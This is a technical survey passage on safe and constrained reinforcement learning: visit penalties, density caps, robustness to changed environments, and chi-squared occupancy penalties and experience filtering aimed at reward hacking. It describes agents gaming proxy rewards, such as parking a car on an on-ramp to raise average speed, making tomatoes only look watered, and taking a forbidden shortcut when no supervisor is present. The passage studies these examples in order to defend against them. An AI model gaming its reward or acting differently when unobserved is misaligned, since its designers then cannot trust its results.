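*Cautious Reinforcement Learning via Distributional Risk in the Dual Domain* (Zhang, Bedi and colleagues, 2020) adds to the linear programme a penalty on visits, which it calls "caution". The agent maximises J(π) − λρ(μ), and the designer chooses the penalty function ρ.

One choice keeps the agent in a safe set for more than 1 − δ of the time:

ρ(μ) = −log(μ(safe set) − (1 − δ))

This penalty is a barrier because it rises to infinity as the agent approaches the limit. Suppose the limit δ is 5% and each step outside the safe set earns 1 more than a step inside. If the agent can divide its time freely, the best share outside is 5% − λ, which is 4% for λ = 0.01 and 4.9% for λ = 0.001. With λ = 0.05 or more, the agent never leaves the safe set. With a similar barrier for several tasks, any positive weight ensures that the agent meets every requirement, provided some policy can meet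 them all, and a larger weight only adds a margin. Zhang and colleagues write that a large enough weight ensures this, but the weight does not need to be large. The barrier is undefined beyond the limit, so training has to begin with a policy that already respects it.

When there are several known danger zones, ρ can instead be the agent's highest exposure to any one of them. A drone that spends 3% of its time over each of three neighbourhoods, 9% in total, then has a lower penalty than one that spends 4% over a single neighbourhood. That makes sense if the designer wants to share the risk among residents, but less so if any of the zones could destroy the drone.

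When demonstrations are available, Zhang and colleagues use the KL divergence from the agent's visit distribution to the demonstrated one. They compare only states if the demonstrations lack actions. They mention the Wasserstein distance, total variation and a simple quadratic as alternatives.

They also penalise the variance of the reward per step, which is not convex. A policy that earns 0 at every step has no variance, and neither does one that always earns 1, but an equal mixture of the two has a variance of 0.25. For this case they alternate between two easier problems and guarantee only an approximately stationary point, which may not be the best policy.

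### Learning the visits from samples

The linear programme requires the transition probabilities P. Zhang and colleagues replace them with a simulator that can start from any state and action. Their algorithm is primal-dual, which means that it adjusts the visits μ together with a price v(s) for breaking the balance equation in each state. It starts with uniform visits and repeats four steps:

1. Draw a state-action pair, usually in proportion to μ and occasionally at random.
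2. Get a reward r and a next state s′ from the simulator.
3. Raise v for the state just left, and lower it for s′ and for a randomly drawn starting state.
4. Multiply each μ(s, a) by an exponential factor that grows with r + γv(s′) − v(s) for the sampled pair and shrinks with the slope of the penalty for every pair. Then rescale μ to the right total.

If a state's share of time under μ is smaller than the share flowing into it, v falls at that state on average, and the fourth step then increases the state's share. The final answer is the average of μ over all rounds.

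With N state-action pairs and a penalty whose slope never exceeds σ, the number of samples needed for an error of ε is proportional to

N log N · (1 + 2λσ)² / ((1 − γ)⁴ ε²)

The bound grows nearly linearly in N, which matches the best possible rate without a penalty, but its other factors can make it large. For a 10 × 10 grid with four actions, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and no penalty, the expression is about 2.4 billion, before multiplying by an unspecified constant. A penalty with λσ = 1 multiplies it by nine, and raising γ to 0.99 multiplies it by 10,000. This is a worst-case bound, so far fewer samples may be enough in practice.

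The bound also doesn't apply to the barrier as written, because the barrier's slope grows without limit near the boundary. KL has the same problem in states the demonstrators never visited. Zhang and colleagues solve it by setting a minimum value for both distributions, which they suggest could be as low as 10⁻¹⁵. Because the logarithm of 10¹⁵ is about 35, the penalty for entering an undemonstrated state is then at most about 36λ per step instead of infinite.

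Two experiments used a 10 × 10 grid with four actions and random slips. The first was a maze with two routes to the goal, one of which passed cells with large negative rewards. The agent with a variance penalty avoided those cells. Over 100 simulated runs, its average return was comparable to the ordinary agent's, and its returns had lower variance.

In the second experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained a base policy in a world where each step gave a reward of −5 in a danger area, 0.3 in the safe area and 1 at the goal. They then changed the danger area's reward to 0 and raised the probability of moving in the chosen direction from 0.4 to 0.6. An agent with a KL penalty for departing from the base policy's visits learned faster and spent less time in the old danger area than one without the penalty. They compare this to a mouse that refuses food after an experimenter has switched off the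 electric current in it.

A reward of 0 could mean that the danger is gone, or that the designer of the new reward forgot about it. The penalty keeps the agent away in both cases, which protects it if the danger remains but needlessly restricts it otherwise. The test was also fairly easy, because 0 was less than the 0.3 available elsewhere, so the reward and the penalty both favoured avoiding the area.

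### Caps on visits to each state

A penalty sets how much reward the agent loses per visit to a state, but does not fix the number of visits. *Density Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Qin, Chen and Fan, 2021) instead has the designer set a minimum and a maximum for the density of each state, which is the expected discounted number of visits, μ(s)/(1 − γ). The algorithm then finds how much to adjust the reward for each visit to meet those limits.

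The key result is a duality with Q-functions. Give each state a price σ₊(s) for its upper limit and a subsidy σ₋(s) for its lower limit. At the right values, a policy that solves the constrained problem also maximises the ordinary Q-function for the reward

r(s, a) + σ₋(s) − σ₊(s)

The algorithm starts with every penalty at zero, trains a policy on this reward with any standard method, and measures the resulting state density. It then raises each penalty in proportion to the excess over the cap, or lowers it towards zero if the density is below the cap. For lower limits, it raises bonuses in proportion to the shortfall and lowers them towards zero if the density is above the limit. In continuous spaces, the method estimates density by placing a small bump around each visited state.

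Qin and colleagues present limits on expected cost as a special case of density limits. Both are linear inequalities on μ in the linear programme, but neither can conveniently replace the other. Capping a thousand states separately with cost limits would take a thousand cost functions. To limit the time spent in all hot states together to 5% using separate density caps, one would have to decide how to divide the 5% among the states.

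In the main experiment, electric vehicles crossed a map of Manhattan with 1,024 intersections and 137 charging stations. The vehicles had to keep enough charge without crowding the stations. All the methods met the energy limit, but three earlier algorithms that limit expected costs exceeded the caps on vehicle density at some stations. The new method stayed within the caps and earned the highest reward, averaged over ten trials. However, the density adds up visits over whole episodes, so a station could meet its cap and still have a long queue at certain times.

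In a motor-control task, an earlier method stopped increasing the power when the motor grew hot but did not reduce it, so the motor stayed hot. The new method reduced the power until the motor cooled. A delivery-network task compared the rule for updating prices with a random search for prices. With 10 service points and the loosest requirement, the rule took 1.35 seconds and the search took 164 seconds. With 100 points and the strictest requirement, the rule took 154 seconds, while the search found no solution within its 600-second limit.

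### Violations during training

Qin and colleagues acknowledge occasional violations early in training, which occur because the method's penalties start at zero and rise only after the agent has exceeded a cap. A KL penalty has an advantage if training starts from the base policy, since the agent then begins at the reference and is penalized for leaving it.

Violations can also recur later. Suppose the agent earns 3 more per step in the hazard, its time there is capped at 5%, and each round changes the penalty per step by the agent's share of time there minus the cap. The agent spends the first four rounds entirely in the hazard, while the penalty climbs from 0 to 3.8. It then leaves, and the penalty falls by 0.05 per round until it drops below 3 and the agent returns for one round. From then on, the agent spends about one round in twenty in the hazard. Its average over rounds meets the cap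 exactly, but no single policy spends 5% of its time there.

Qin and colleagues avoid this in their convergence proof by assuming that the objective is strongly curved, and they suggest adding a curved term where it is not. A KL penalty would work as that term. With λ = 1 and a reference visit rate of 1%, a Lagrange multiplier of 1.35 holds the agent's visit rate steady at 5%.

*Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (Wolf, Fatkhullin and He, 2026) does without Lagrange multipliers. The agent spreads its visits as evenly as possible within a convex limit, such as a maximum cost or a maximum KL divergence from a reference policy's visits. The penalty is λ times the square of the excess, and it is zero inside the limit. In the two-state example, the agent would settle above the 5% cap by 1.5/λ, so λ = 100 gives 6.5% and λ = 1,000 gives 5.15%. Unlike a barrier,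 this penalty usually lets the agent stray slightly outside the limit, but training can start inside or outside it.

Wolf and colleagues' guarantee covers the last policy that training produces, rather than an average over rounds. On a gridworld, they compared the method with a primal-dual algorithm over the last 1,000 rounds of ten runs. The new method's policies were within 0.1 of the safety limit 97% of the time, against 65% for the primal-dual ones. On a task of swinging up a pole on a cart, the figures were 97% and 70%. Setting the weight λ too high mainly slowed training. On the grid, raising it from 0.005 to 100 increased the time to converge from 2,200 rounds to 10,000. In theory, halving the permitted error multiplies the required number of trajectories by about 64, though they expect that their analysis overstates how many are needed.

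### Averages and single episodes

Even a policy that meets its limit exactly can fail badly in rare episodes. Suppose an insulin pump is allowed to leave patients with dangerously low blood sugar at most 1% of the time. Under policy A, every patient has low blood sugar for 1.7 hours a week, in short spells. Under policy B, one patient in 100 has it all week and the others never do. Both policies average 1%, so if the state records only the blood sugar level, no penalty on undiscounted visits can distinguish them, as with the two robots in the hot zone.

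Policy B resembles the output of the price-adjusting algorithm above if each patient is treated with the policy from a randomly chosen round. *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) also proves its guarantee for a mixture of policies. We can infer little about an individual episode from such a guarantee, but converting the mixture's average visits into a single randomized policy can spread the harm more evenly.

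Malo, Viitasaari and colleagues (2025), in *Convex Regularization and Convergence of Policy Gradient Flows under Safety Constraints*, require the limit to hold in every episode, except for events of probability zero. They add the remaining safety budget z to the state and update it after each step:

zₜ₊₁ = (zₜ − g(sₜ, aₜ)) / β

Here g is the cost of the step and β is the discount factor for costs. Dividing by β converts the budget to the next step's scale, because later costs count for less. A barrier penalises the agent more as z approaches zero, so the policy can become more careful as the budget runs out. With a budget of three hours and β = 1, the pump would have to treat the hundredth patient differently by the third hour.

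*Provably Efficient RL for Linear MDPs under Instantaneous Safety Constraints* (2025) addresses an even stricter requirement, a limit at every step. The table applies each form to the two pumps.

| Form | What the designer sets | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on visits | Price of low blood sugar | Same penalty as B | Same penalty as A |
| Limit on the average | 1% of the time | Passes | Passes |
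| Limit for every patient | 3 hours a week | Passes | Fails |
| Limit at every step | Never low | Fails | Fails |

Stricter guarantees are harder to meet. The theory of Malo and colleagues assumes that the agent always has some action that keeps it within budget. If a faulty sensor could cause four hours of low blood sugar whatever the pump does, no policy would meet the three-hour limit, however unlikely the fault. A policy could still meet a limit on the average number of hours if the fault were rare enough.

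### When the environment changes

A policy may respect any of these limits in the simulator but break it in the real world, and the best policies are particularly at risk. *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that if the best unconstrained policy breaks a cost limit, the best constrained policy uses up the whole budget. If it had any budget left, mixing in a little of the unconstrained policy would raise the reward without breaking the limit. In that case, the best policy under a 5% cap reaches 5%, and a slightly more slippery floor may be enough to push the agent past it.

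One answer is to require safety in a set of possible environments. Let P̂(· | s, a) be the simulator's distribution over next states. The policy must respect the limit under the worst distribution within Wasserstein distance ε of P̂(· | s, a). The distance here compares environments, whereas elsewhere it has compared the agent's behaviour with a reference.

Suppose the simulator always places a robot 2 metres from a cliff, a fall costs 100, and ε is 0.02 metres. The worst distribution in the ball has 1% of its probability over the edge, for an expected cost of 1. A KL ball would contain no such distribution, because the simulator never puts the robot over the edge.

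*Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees*, by Queeney and colleagues, turns this idea into a training method. Its main theorem replaces the search over distributions with a search over shifts that move each next state the agent reached to a worse one, with an average transport cost of at most ε. One small network learns the shifts that most reduce future reward, and another learns those that most increase future safety costs. The algorithm uses the shifted states only to compute Q-values, so the agent never visits them.

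The theorem fails in the cliff example because the simulator has only one landing point. Shifting that point by 0.02 metres does not take it over the edge, so the worst cost over all shifts is 0 instead of 1. Spreading the landing points smoothly would restore the equality, because a shift could then move 1% of them over the edge. In the implementation, all recorded transitions share one budget, which would allow a few large shifts. But Queeney and colleagues also cap each shift at twice the typical size, so the method prepares the agent for small, steady changes rather than rare large ones.

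The ground cost is the squared percentage change in how far each coordinate moves during a step, and the typical shift was 2%. A joint that would have moved 10 degrees might therefore move 10.2 degrees. A coordinate that does not move cannot shift, so this cost excludes disturbances such as a gust of wind pushing a stationary robot.

They tested the method on five simulated tasks with a pole on a cart, a two-legged walker and a four-legged robot. Each episode had 1,000 steps, and on average at most 100 of them could be unsafe. After training in one environment, the agents faced others in which the pole was up to 25% longer or shorter, the walker's torso was between a third and five thirds of its original length, or the four-legged robot's torso was up to 50% denser or lighter. The table gives reward and cost relative to standard safe reinforcement learning.

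| Method | Policies within the limit | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard safe reinforcement learning | 51% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Optimal transport shifts | 87% | 1.06 | 0.34 |
| Adversary takes 10% of actions | 88% | 0.95 | 0.28 |
| Adversary takes 5% of actions | 82% | 1.05 | 0.48 |
| Training across half the test range | 76% | 1.14 | 0.72 |
| Training across a range of the wrong parameter | 55% | 1.02 | 1.02 |
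| Worst case over a distribution of environments | 80% | 1.08 | 0.51 |

The stronger adversary matched the new method on safety but took harmful actions during training, which led to the highest training costs of any method on the four-legged robot. Training across many environments raised the reward most, but it needs an adjustable simulator and helped little when the designers varied the wrong parameter. The transport shifts needed neither harmful actions nor an adjustable simulator, though they usually reduced the reward in the original environment.

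These are the strongest safety results for optimal transport in the cases so far, because the method was compared with serious alternatives and tested under changes it does not simulate. Still, 13% of the policies broke the limit. The limit also applied only to an average, so a policy that met it could still resemble pump B. The designer also has to choose the radius of the ball, which excludes the real environment if it is too small and makes the agent more cautious than necessary if it is too large.

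Wasserstein balls can also cover errors in the agent's estimates. *Safe Wasserstein Constrained Deep Q-Learning* (2020) places one around the errors of the Q-functions that predict future safety costs, and tightens each limit by the worst error in the ball. In a case study on fast charging of lithium-ion batteries, the method was generally safer than conventional ones. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains for the worst case over a set of objectives, in case the objective on state visits is itself wrong. Its experiments cover exploration and the safety training of language models.

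## Chi-squared penalties against reward hacking

Cost limits and caps on visits cover only the harms that the designer has listed. Reward hacking often exploits something the designer left out, so a defence against it has to limit unlisted harms. One way is to stop the agent from doing anything much more often than a trusted source does.

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed an agent of this kind, the quantiliser, in a paper for a 2016 workshop. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives her example of the problem: an agent with the task of winning money on the stock market, and no regard for whether it causes a crash. A quantiliser starts from a base distribution ν over actions, such as the trades that people make. It ranks the actions by expected profit and picks one at random from the top fraction q, keeping their relative frequencies. With q = 10%, every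 action in the top tenth becomes ten times as likely as before, and the agent never takes the others. The density ratio therefore never exceeds 1/q, and for any harm g that is never negative,

Σ μ(a) g(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ ν(a) g(a)

If one in a million human trades crashes the market, at most one in 100,000 of the quantiliser's trades will, even if the designer never thought about crashes.

The factor of ten applies to each choice, so an agent that quantilises six times in a row can make a bad sequence a million times as likely as it was under the base. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method from single choices to policies in finite environments and gives a polynomial-time algorithm for finding the policy. LessWrong's *Quantilization* nevertheless calls the quantiliser more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

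A quantiliser with q = 10% has a chi-squared divergence of 1/q − 1 = 9 from its base. Limiting chi-squared to 9 is a weaker safeguard than using the quantiliser, because chi-squared depends on the average density ratio, not the largest. If the base meets a disaster once in 10,000 steps, the quantiliser can meet it at most ten times as often, while another agent with the same chi-squared could meet it 300 times as often. But a training algorithm can follow the derivative of chi-squared, and limiting chi-squared leads to a guarantee about the reward that the designer meant to write.

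### A reward that correlates with the intended one

Laidlaw and colleagues call the written reward a proxy and the intended one the true reward. They require a proxy to have a correlation r above zero with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. An earlier definition, by Skalse and colleagues, counted a proxy as unhackable only if it was a multiple of the true reward, which hardly any written reward is. Correlation under the base policy is a much looser requirement, and it allows the two rewards to differ by any amount for states and actions that the base policy never visits.

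In one simulation, an agent controls a few of the cars merging onto a highway. The designer wants short commutes and rewards average speed, a reasonable proxy because higher speeds mean shorter commutes in ordinary traffic. The agent learns to park a car on the on-ramp. Highway traffic then flows freely and the average speed rises, but the cars behind the parked one never arrive.

The main theorem compares a policy with the base policy on both rewards. If each gain is measured in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy, then

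true gain ≥ (1/r) · [proxy gain − √(1 − r²) · √χ²(μ‖ν)]

The proof reuses the chi-squared bound on expected cost. P and T are the proxy and true rewards, each rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy. The difference e = P − rT is the part of the proxy that doesn't track the true reward. Under the base policy, e has mean 0 and variance 1 + r² − 2r² = 1 − r². Applying the earlier bound to e instead of a cost shows that the agent's average e is at most √(1 − r²) · √χ². This average equals the proxy gain minus r times the true gain, and rearranging gives the theorem.

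Suppose r = 0.8, the agent's proxy gain is one standard deviation and chi-squared is 1. Since √(1 − 0.64) = 0.6, the true gain is at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5.

The designer can't measure the true gain, but she can maximise the bound on it. Dropping constants and returning to the proxy's own units leaves

maximise J(π) − λ √χ²(μ‖ν), with λ = σ √(1 − r²),

where J is the expected proxy reward and σ is the proxy's standard deviation under the base policy. For r = 0.8 the weight is 0.6σ. It falls to 0.2σ for r = 0.98 and never exceeds σ, however poor the proxy.

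The base policy scores zero on the bound, so a policy that maximises the bound can't do worse than the base on the true reward, but it may not do better. For every r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct an environment in which some policy improves on the base in both rewards without entering any new state, yet the bound never rises above zero. Maximising the bound there guarantees no improvement, and the agent might copy the base policy.

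### A tighter bound

The numerical example was the most favourable case possible, since applying the same inequality to P alone shows that the proxy gain never exceeds √χ², and in the example both equal 1. But they can be equal only if the agent has shifted its visits exactly in proportion to the proxy, and then the true gain is 0.8, above the guaranteed 0.5.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, derived a bound without this slack by solving for the worst true reward that has correlation r with the proxy:

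true gain ≥ r · (proxy gain) − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − (proxy gain)²)

Some of the shift in visits is needed to produce the proxy gain, and only the rest can lower the true reward. In the example, the whole shift is needed, so the bound is 0.8. With the same proxy gain and a chi-squared of 2, the older bound is 0.19 and the newer one is 0.20.

Both bounds are positive exactly when the proxy gain exceeds √(1 − r²) · √χ². So the newer bound can guarantee a larger improvement and change which policy ranks best, but it never guarantees an improvement when the older one doesn't.

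### Why KL is too lenient with rare states

The correlation barely limits the proxy's error in states that the base policy rarely visits. Suppose r = 0.8 and the base policy visits some state once in a million steps. The proxy could overstate the value of that state by 600 standard deviations, because an error of that size adds only 600²/1,000,000 = 0.36 to the variance of e, which is the amount the correlation allows.

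An agent that spends 1% of its time in the rare state gains six standard deviations of worthless proxy reward. Its KL divergence from the base is only 0.08, so a KL penalty would need a weight of more than 73 to outweigh this gain. The chi-squared divergence is about 100, so the theorem's penalty is 0.6 × √100 = 6, which equals the gain. The weight of 0.6 works however rare the state is, while the KL weight needed rises as the state becomes rarer.

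### Why action penalties can't give such a guarantee

The theorem compares occupancy measures, and Laidlaw and colleagues use a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes to show how this differs from penalizing changes in actions. The agent chooses insulin doses, and the proxy puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. In any given situation, the trained agent gives slightly less insulin than the base policy, so their doses look almost the same. But blood sugar carries over from one step to the next, and under the trained policy it ends up far outside the healthy range.

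Their proof that no action penalty is safe in every environment uses only four states. Two of them set the correlation. The other two work like the room and the stairwell. The base policy leaves the room with probability 1 − γ at each step, and the new policy leaves with twice that probability. In the room the true reward is 1 and the proxy is −1, and in the stairwell the signs are reversed.

With γ = 0.99 and r = 0.8, the new policy gains 0.033 in proxy reward and loses 0.033 in true reward. The KL action penalty, averaged over the agent's time, is 0.00013, so λ would have to exceed about 250 to deter the agent. With γ = 0.999, λ would have to exceed 2,500, although the loss in true reward is nearly the same. A designer who knew the danger in advance could choose such a weight, but it would also rule out most harmless changes in behaviour. The occupancy penalty from the theorem is 0.063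 in both cases, almost twice the proxy gain, and its weight stays at 0.6.

### The algorithm

ORPO, short for occupancy-regularised policy optimisation, trains an agent on the theorem's objective. Each round has five steps:

1. Run the agent and the base policy, and record the states and actions of both.
2. Train a discriminator to tell the two sets apart. Its output d̂ estimates the logarithm of the density ratio w.
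3. Average exp(d̂) − 1 over the agent's visits to estimate chi-squared.
4. Replace each reward R with R − (λ/√χ²) · (exp(d̂) − 1).
5. Update the policy on the new rewards with proximal policy optimisation, a standard algorithm that keeps each change to the policy small.

The fourth step agrees with the derivative recipe, which gives 2(w − 1) for chi-squared. Taking the square root divides this by 2√χ², leaving (w − 1)/√χ². The average of w − 1 over the agent's visits is χ², so the average penalty per step is λ√χ², as in the objective.

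However, the square root makes the agent's response to λ abrupt, as it was with total variation, so λ is harder to choose. In the earlier example, the reference spent 1% of its time in a hazard that gave 3 extra reward per step, and an ordinary chi-squared penalty with λ = 1 held the agent at 2.5%. With only two states, √χ² rises linearly with the fraction of time the agent spends in the hazard, with a slope of about 10. The agent therefore stays at 1% if λ is above about 0.3 and spends all its time in the hazard if λ is below that.

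Two practical adjustments make the theorem apply less directly. Because exp(d̂) can become enormous, Laidlaw and colleagues clip the penalty term to a fixed range. A clipped penalty is finite even in a state that the base policy never visits, so a large enough proxy reward can outweigh it. Making the clipping range ten times larger or smaller had little effect on their results, but training without clipping broke down. They also discard the top and bottom 1% of values when they estimate chi-squared. This usually makes the estimate too low, which makes the penalty stricter because the estimate is in the denominator.

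### What the experiments found

The ORPO experiments covered traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing, a gridworld with tomato plants, and the fine-tuning of a language model. In the language model setting, action and occupancy penalties coincide.

| Environment | Proxy reward | What the proxy misses | Base policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Average speed | Commute times | Imitates a standard model of human drivers |
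| Pandemic | Infections and restrictions | Political cost | Imitates hand-written and real government strategies |
| Insulin | Mainly the cost of insulin | The patient's health | Imitates a conventional insulin controller |
| Tomatoes | Tomatoes that look watered | A sprinkler that makes them all look watered | Trained on the true reward, with 10% random actions |

The next table gives the median true reward over five random seeds, at the best penalty weight for each method. Higher is better, and the traffic and insulin figures are in thousands.

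| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Insulin | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| Action KL | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| Action chi-squared | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 |
| State occupancy KL | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 | 7.07 |
| State occupancy chi-squared | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | 9.07 |
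| State-action occupancy KL | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 |
| State-action occupancy chi-squared | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, the agent did far worse than the base policy in every environment. The insulin results are the clearest evidence for occupancy penalties. Even at their best weights, both action penalties left the patient slightly worse off than the base policy did. The state-action chi-squared penalty achieved 86% of the improvement that training on the true reward would have brought. In the traffic environment, the action penalties worked nearly as well as the state-action chi-squared penalty and better than the chi-squared penalty on states alone. In the pandemic environment, the states-only penalty achieved only about a sixth of the possible improvement.

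The advantage of chi-squared over KL is less consistent. KL on states gave the best pandemic result, and the two differ little for insulin when both compare states and actions. The largest gap is in the tomato gridworld, but the table overstates it. The full results include KL runs that scored 7.62 on states and 7.32 on states and actions, still well below the chi-squared scores. The tomato task also makes every occupancy penalty look more effective than it is, since the base policy was already based on the true reward and the agent mainly had to stop making random moves.

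### Choosing the weight without the true reward

Laidlaw and colleagues picked the best weight for each method by looking at the true reward, which a designer can't do. Liu and colleagues make the same objection. The full results allow a fairer test, because the chi-squared runs used the same range of λ/σ in all four environments. The table shows them for state-action occupancy, with the correlation for which the theorem recommends each weight. (The best insulin score is 0.1 higher here than in the main results.)

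| λ/σ | Matching r | Traffic | Pandemic | Insulin | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99995 | −59.11 | −27.16 | −164.0 | 0.53 |
| 0.02 | 0.9998 | −58.21 | −11.17 | −127.0 | 0.60 |
| 0.05 | 0.999 | −54.35 | −11.65 | −93.3 | 9.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.995 | −1.35 | −12.02 | −55.2 | 9.16 |
| 0.2 | 0.98 | −1.15 | −12.18 | −47.5 | 9.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | −1.38 | −12.34 | −50.9 | 8.61 |
| 1 | 0 | −1.85 | −12.20 | −113.3 | 7.99 |
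| Base policy | | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |

A designer who set λ to 0.2σ in every environment would have beaten the base policy in all four, though only barely in the pandemic. At 0.1σ the medians are also better than the base policy's, but the traffic results had a standard deviation of 30, so at least one run must still have been hacking. Below 0.1σ, traffic fails suddenly, and a designer who lowered the weight step by step would see almost no trouble until the on-ramp was blocked.

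The bottom insulin score falls below the theorem's guarantee. At λ = σ the penalty is as strong as the theorem ever requires, so the best policy can't do worse than the base policy, but the trained agent scored −113.3 against the base's −72.6. The theorem assumes exact density ratios and a policy that maximises the objective, so the error must come from the estimates or the training.

The designer could instead estimate the correlation r and use the formula. She would have people judge a sample of the base policy's steps, then compare their judgements with the proxy. If she has trained the proxy on such judgements, she can use its error to find a lower bound on r. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that r is at least 0.8 if the mean squared error is at most 20% of the true reward's variance.

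Rare disasters are again a problem because a sample can miss them. Suppose the true reward equals the proxy, except that a disaster unrelated to the proxy lowers the true reward by 100 once in 10,000 steps, and the proxy has a standard deviation of 1. The disaster adds about as much variance as the proxy has, so the correlation r between the proxy and the true reward is 0.71, and λ should be 0.71σ. A sample of 1,000 steps would miss the disaster nine times out of ten, and the designer would estimate r = 1 and set λ to zero.

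Liu and colleagues train with several values of r and keep the policy with the highest worst-case return, a choice that doesn't require the true reward. This gave r = 0.3 for traffic, 0.7 for the pandemic, 0.9 for insulin and 0.4 for tomatoes. They acknowledge that when nobody knows the real correlation, it isn't clear which worst case is meaningful.

They also found a flaw in ORPO's implementation. The discriminator takes only a few training steps per round, so it underestimates high density ratios, and the trained policies still enter states that the base policy never visits. Training the discriminator for longer greatly reduced this and improved ORPO's worst-case return. Their own method, which maximises the tighter bound with the better-trained discriminator, had an even higher worst-case return and a comparable true reward. But they excluded trajectories that entered states the base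 policy had never visited from the worst-case score, and reported the share of time spent in those states separately. The score therefore omits the states where the proxy could be most wrong.

In the pandemic and insulin environments, their discriminator detected no such states for any method. They suggest that it may have been too poorly trained to detect them, or unable to capture rare events. Laidlaw and colleagues had found that their own discriminator's output matched the exact ratio well for one insulin policy, so the estimate's quality may depend a good deal on the policy and the environment.

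### When no weight works

All of this assumes that a suitable weight exists. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, tested that assumption in four gridworlds, each with a way to cheat:

- In Box Moving, the agent should push a box upwards, but one cell pays a spurious 5 points and using it repeatedly moves the box down.
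- In Absent Supervisor, the shortest route crosses a forbidden cell, which carries a penalty only when a supervisor is present.
- In Tomato Watering, a bucket makes every tomato look watered.
- In Rocks and Diamonds, a switch changes the observed reward for a rock from −1 to 10.

Opryshko and colleagues trained three agents in each world. The frozen agent learned in a version without the cheat and then stopped learning, and it serves as the safe reference. The hacking agent learned from the observed reward, and the intended agent learned from the true reward. They then asked whether any λ gives the intended agent a higher penalised score than both of the others.

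Suppose the frozen agent has an observed reward of 1. The intended agent earns 3 at a distance of 2 from it, and the hacking agent earns 10 at a distance of 3. The intended agent beats the frozen one only if the penalty weight λ is below 1, and beats the hacking one only if λ is above 7, so no weight works. If the hacking agent were at a distance of 20, any λ between about 0.39 and 1 would work. In general, when the hacking agent is more distant than the intended one, a suitable weight exists only if the intended agent's gain in observed reward over the frozen agent, per unit of distance, is larger than the hacking agent's.

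The table shows the percentage of ten random seeds for which at least one weight worked. Opryshko and colleagues turned each agent's Q-values into action probabilities in two ways: a softmax, in which an action's probability rises smoothly with its Q-value, and a rule that takes a random action 5% of the time and the best action otherwise.

| Action rule | Distance | Box Moving | Absent Supervisor | Tomato Watering | Rocks and Diamonds |
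|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | √χ² | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Softmax | KL | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 5% random | √χ² | 60% | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| 5% random | KL | 40% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

In Rocks and Diamonds, no weight worked for any seed. In the other environments, whether a weight worked depends heavily on the action rule, which has little to do with the reward hack. The percentages also somewhat overstate the penalty's success, because a different weight may have worked for each seed.

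The test shows that in these worlds the penalty often can't select the best behaviour, even if the designer knows the exact occupancy measures and can choose λ with hindsight. It doesn't show that penalised training would have led to hacking, because Opryshko and colleagues compared three fixed policies and didn't train an agent with the penalty. A fourth policy might score higher than all three on the penalised objective and still improve on the frozen agent, and a large enough λ always keeps the agent near the frozen policy. The theorem of Laidlaw and colleagues guarantees only that the agent does no worse than its base, which is a weaker goal than matching the intended agent.

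Both studies tested tomato watering and got opposite results, probably mostly because their base policies differed. Laidlaw and colleagues started from an agent that already watered tomatoes well apart from its random moves, so the intended behaviour was close to the base policy. The frozen agent had learned in a world without the bucket, and its training transferred imperfectly. An occupancy penalty seems to work when the base policy is nearly right and visits a wide range of states. It is much less useful when the task requires behaviour the base policy rarely shows, since the intended improvement and the cheat may be equally far from it.

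### Filtering experience instead of penalising distance

Opryshko and colleagues propose modification-considering value learning (MCVL), which filters the experiences the agent learns from instead of comparing occupancy measures. MCVL maintains a reward model that predicts the reward for each state and action. When an observed reward differs noticeably from the prediction, MCVL makes two copies of the agent and trains one with the new experience and one without it. It then runs both copies and scores them with the agent's current reward model and Q-values. If the copy trained with the experience scores lower, MCVL discards the experience and restarts the episode.

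In Box Moving, for example, the spurious 5 points would teach the agent to push the box down. The current reward model, which was trained before the agent reached that cell, gives this behaviour a low score, so the experience never enters the training data.

MCVL needs no safe policy, but it needs some initial data without hacking. For the gridworlds, this data came from versions without the cheat. For three simulated robots, random movements were enough, because they almost never triggered the cheat. The method also needs a way to predict what each copy of the agent would do, and most experiments used the real environment to do so. If the scores are always within ε of the true return, accepting an experience can lower the agent's true return by at most 2ε compared with leaving it out. This limit applies to each decision separately, so small losses could in principle add up over many decisions.

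MCVL performed about as well as agents trained on the true reward across four gridworlds and three robot tasks, with ten seeds each. On the robot tasks, it took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long as ordinary training. In Tomato Watering, it succeeded only with a world model that tracked which tomatoes were really wet. This is a considerable advantage, because the reward hack in that environment works by corrupting the agent's observations.

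The filter may matter less than the clean data. Opryshko and colleagues also tried freezing the reward model after its initial training and training the agent on it without the filter. The resulting agents matched those trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks. The filter made a clear difference in Absent Supervisor, where the agent exploited errors in the frozen reward model. The filter also cannot catch a mistake that the reward model has already learned. Opryshko and colleagues give the example of a boat-racing game in which an agent circles to collect boosts instead of finishing the race. If the reward model learned from the initial data that boosts are valuable, MCVL would let the agent keep circling.

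## Learning from safe and unsafe demonstrations together

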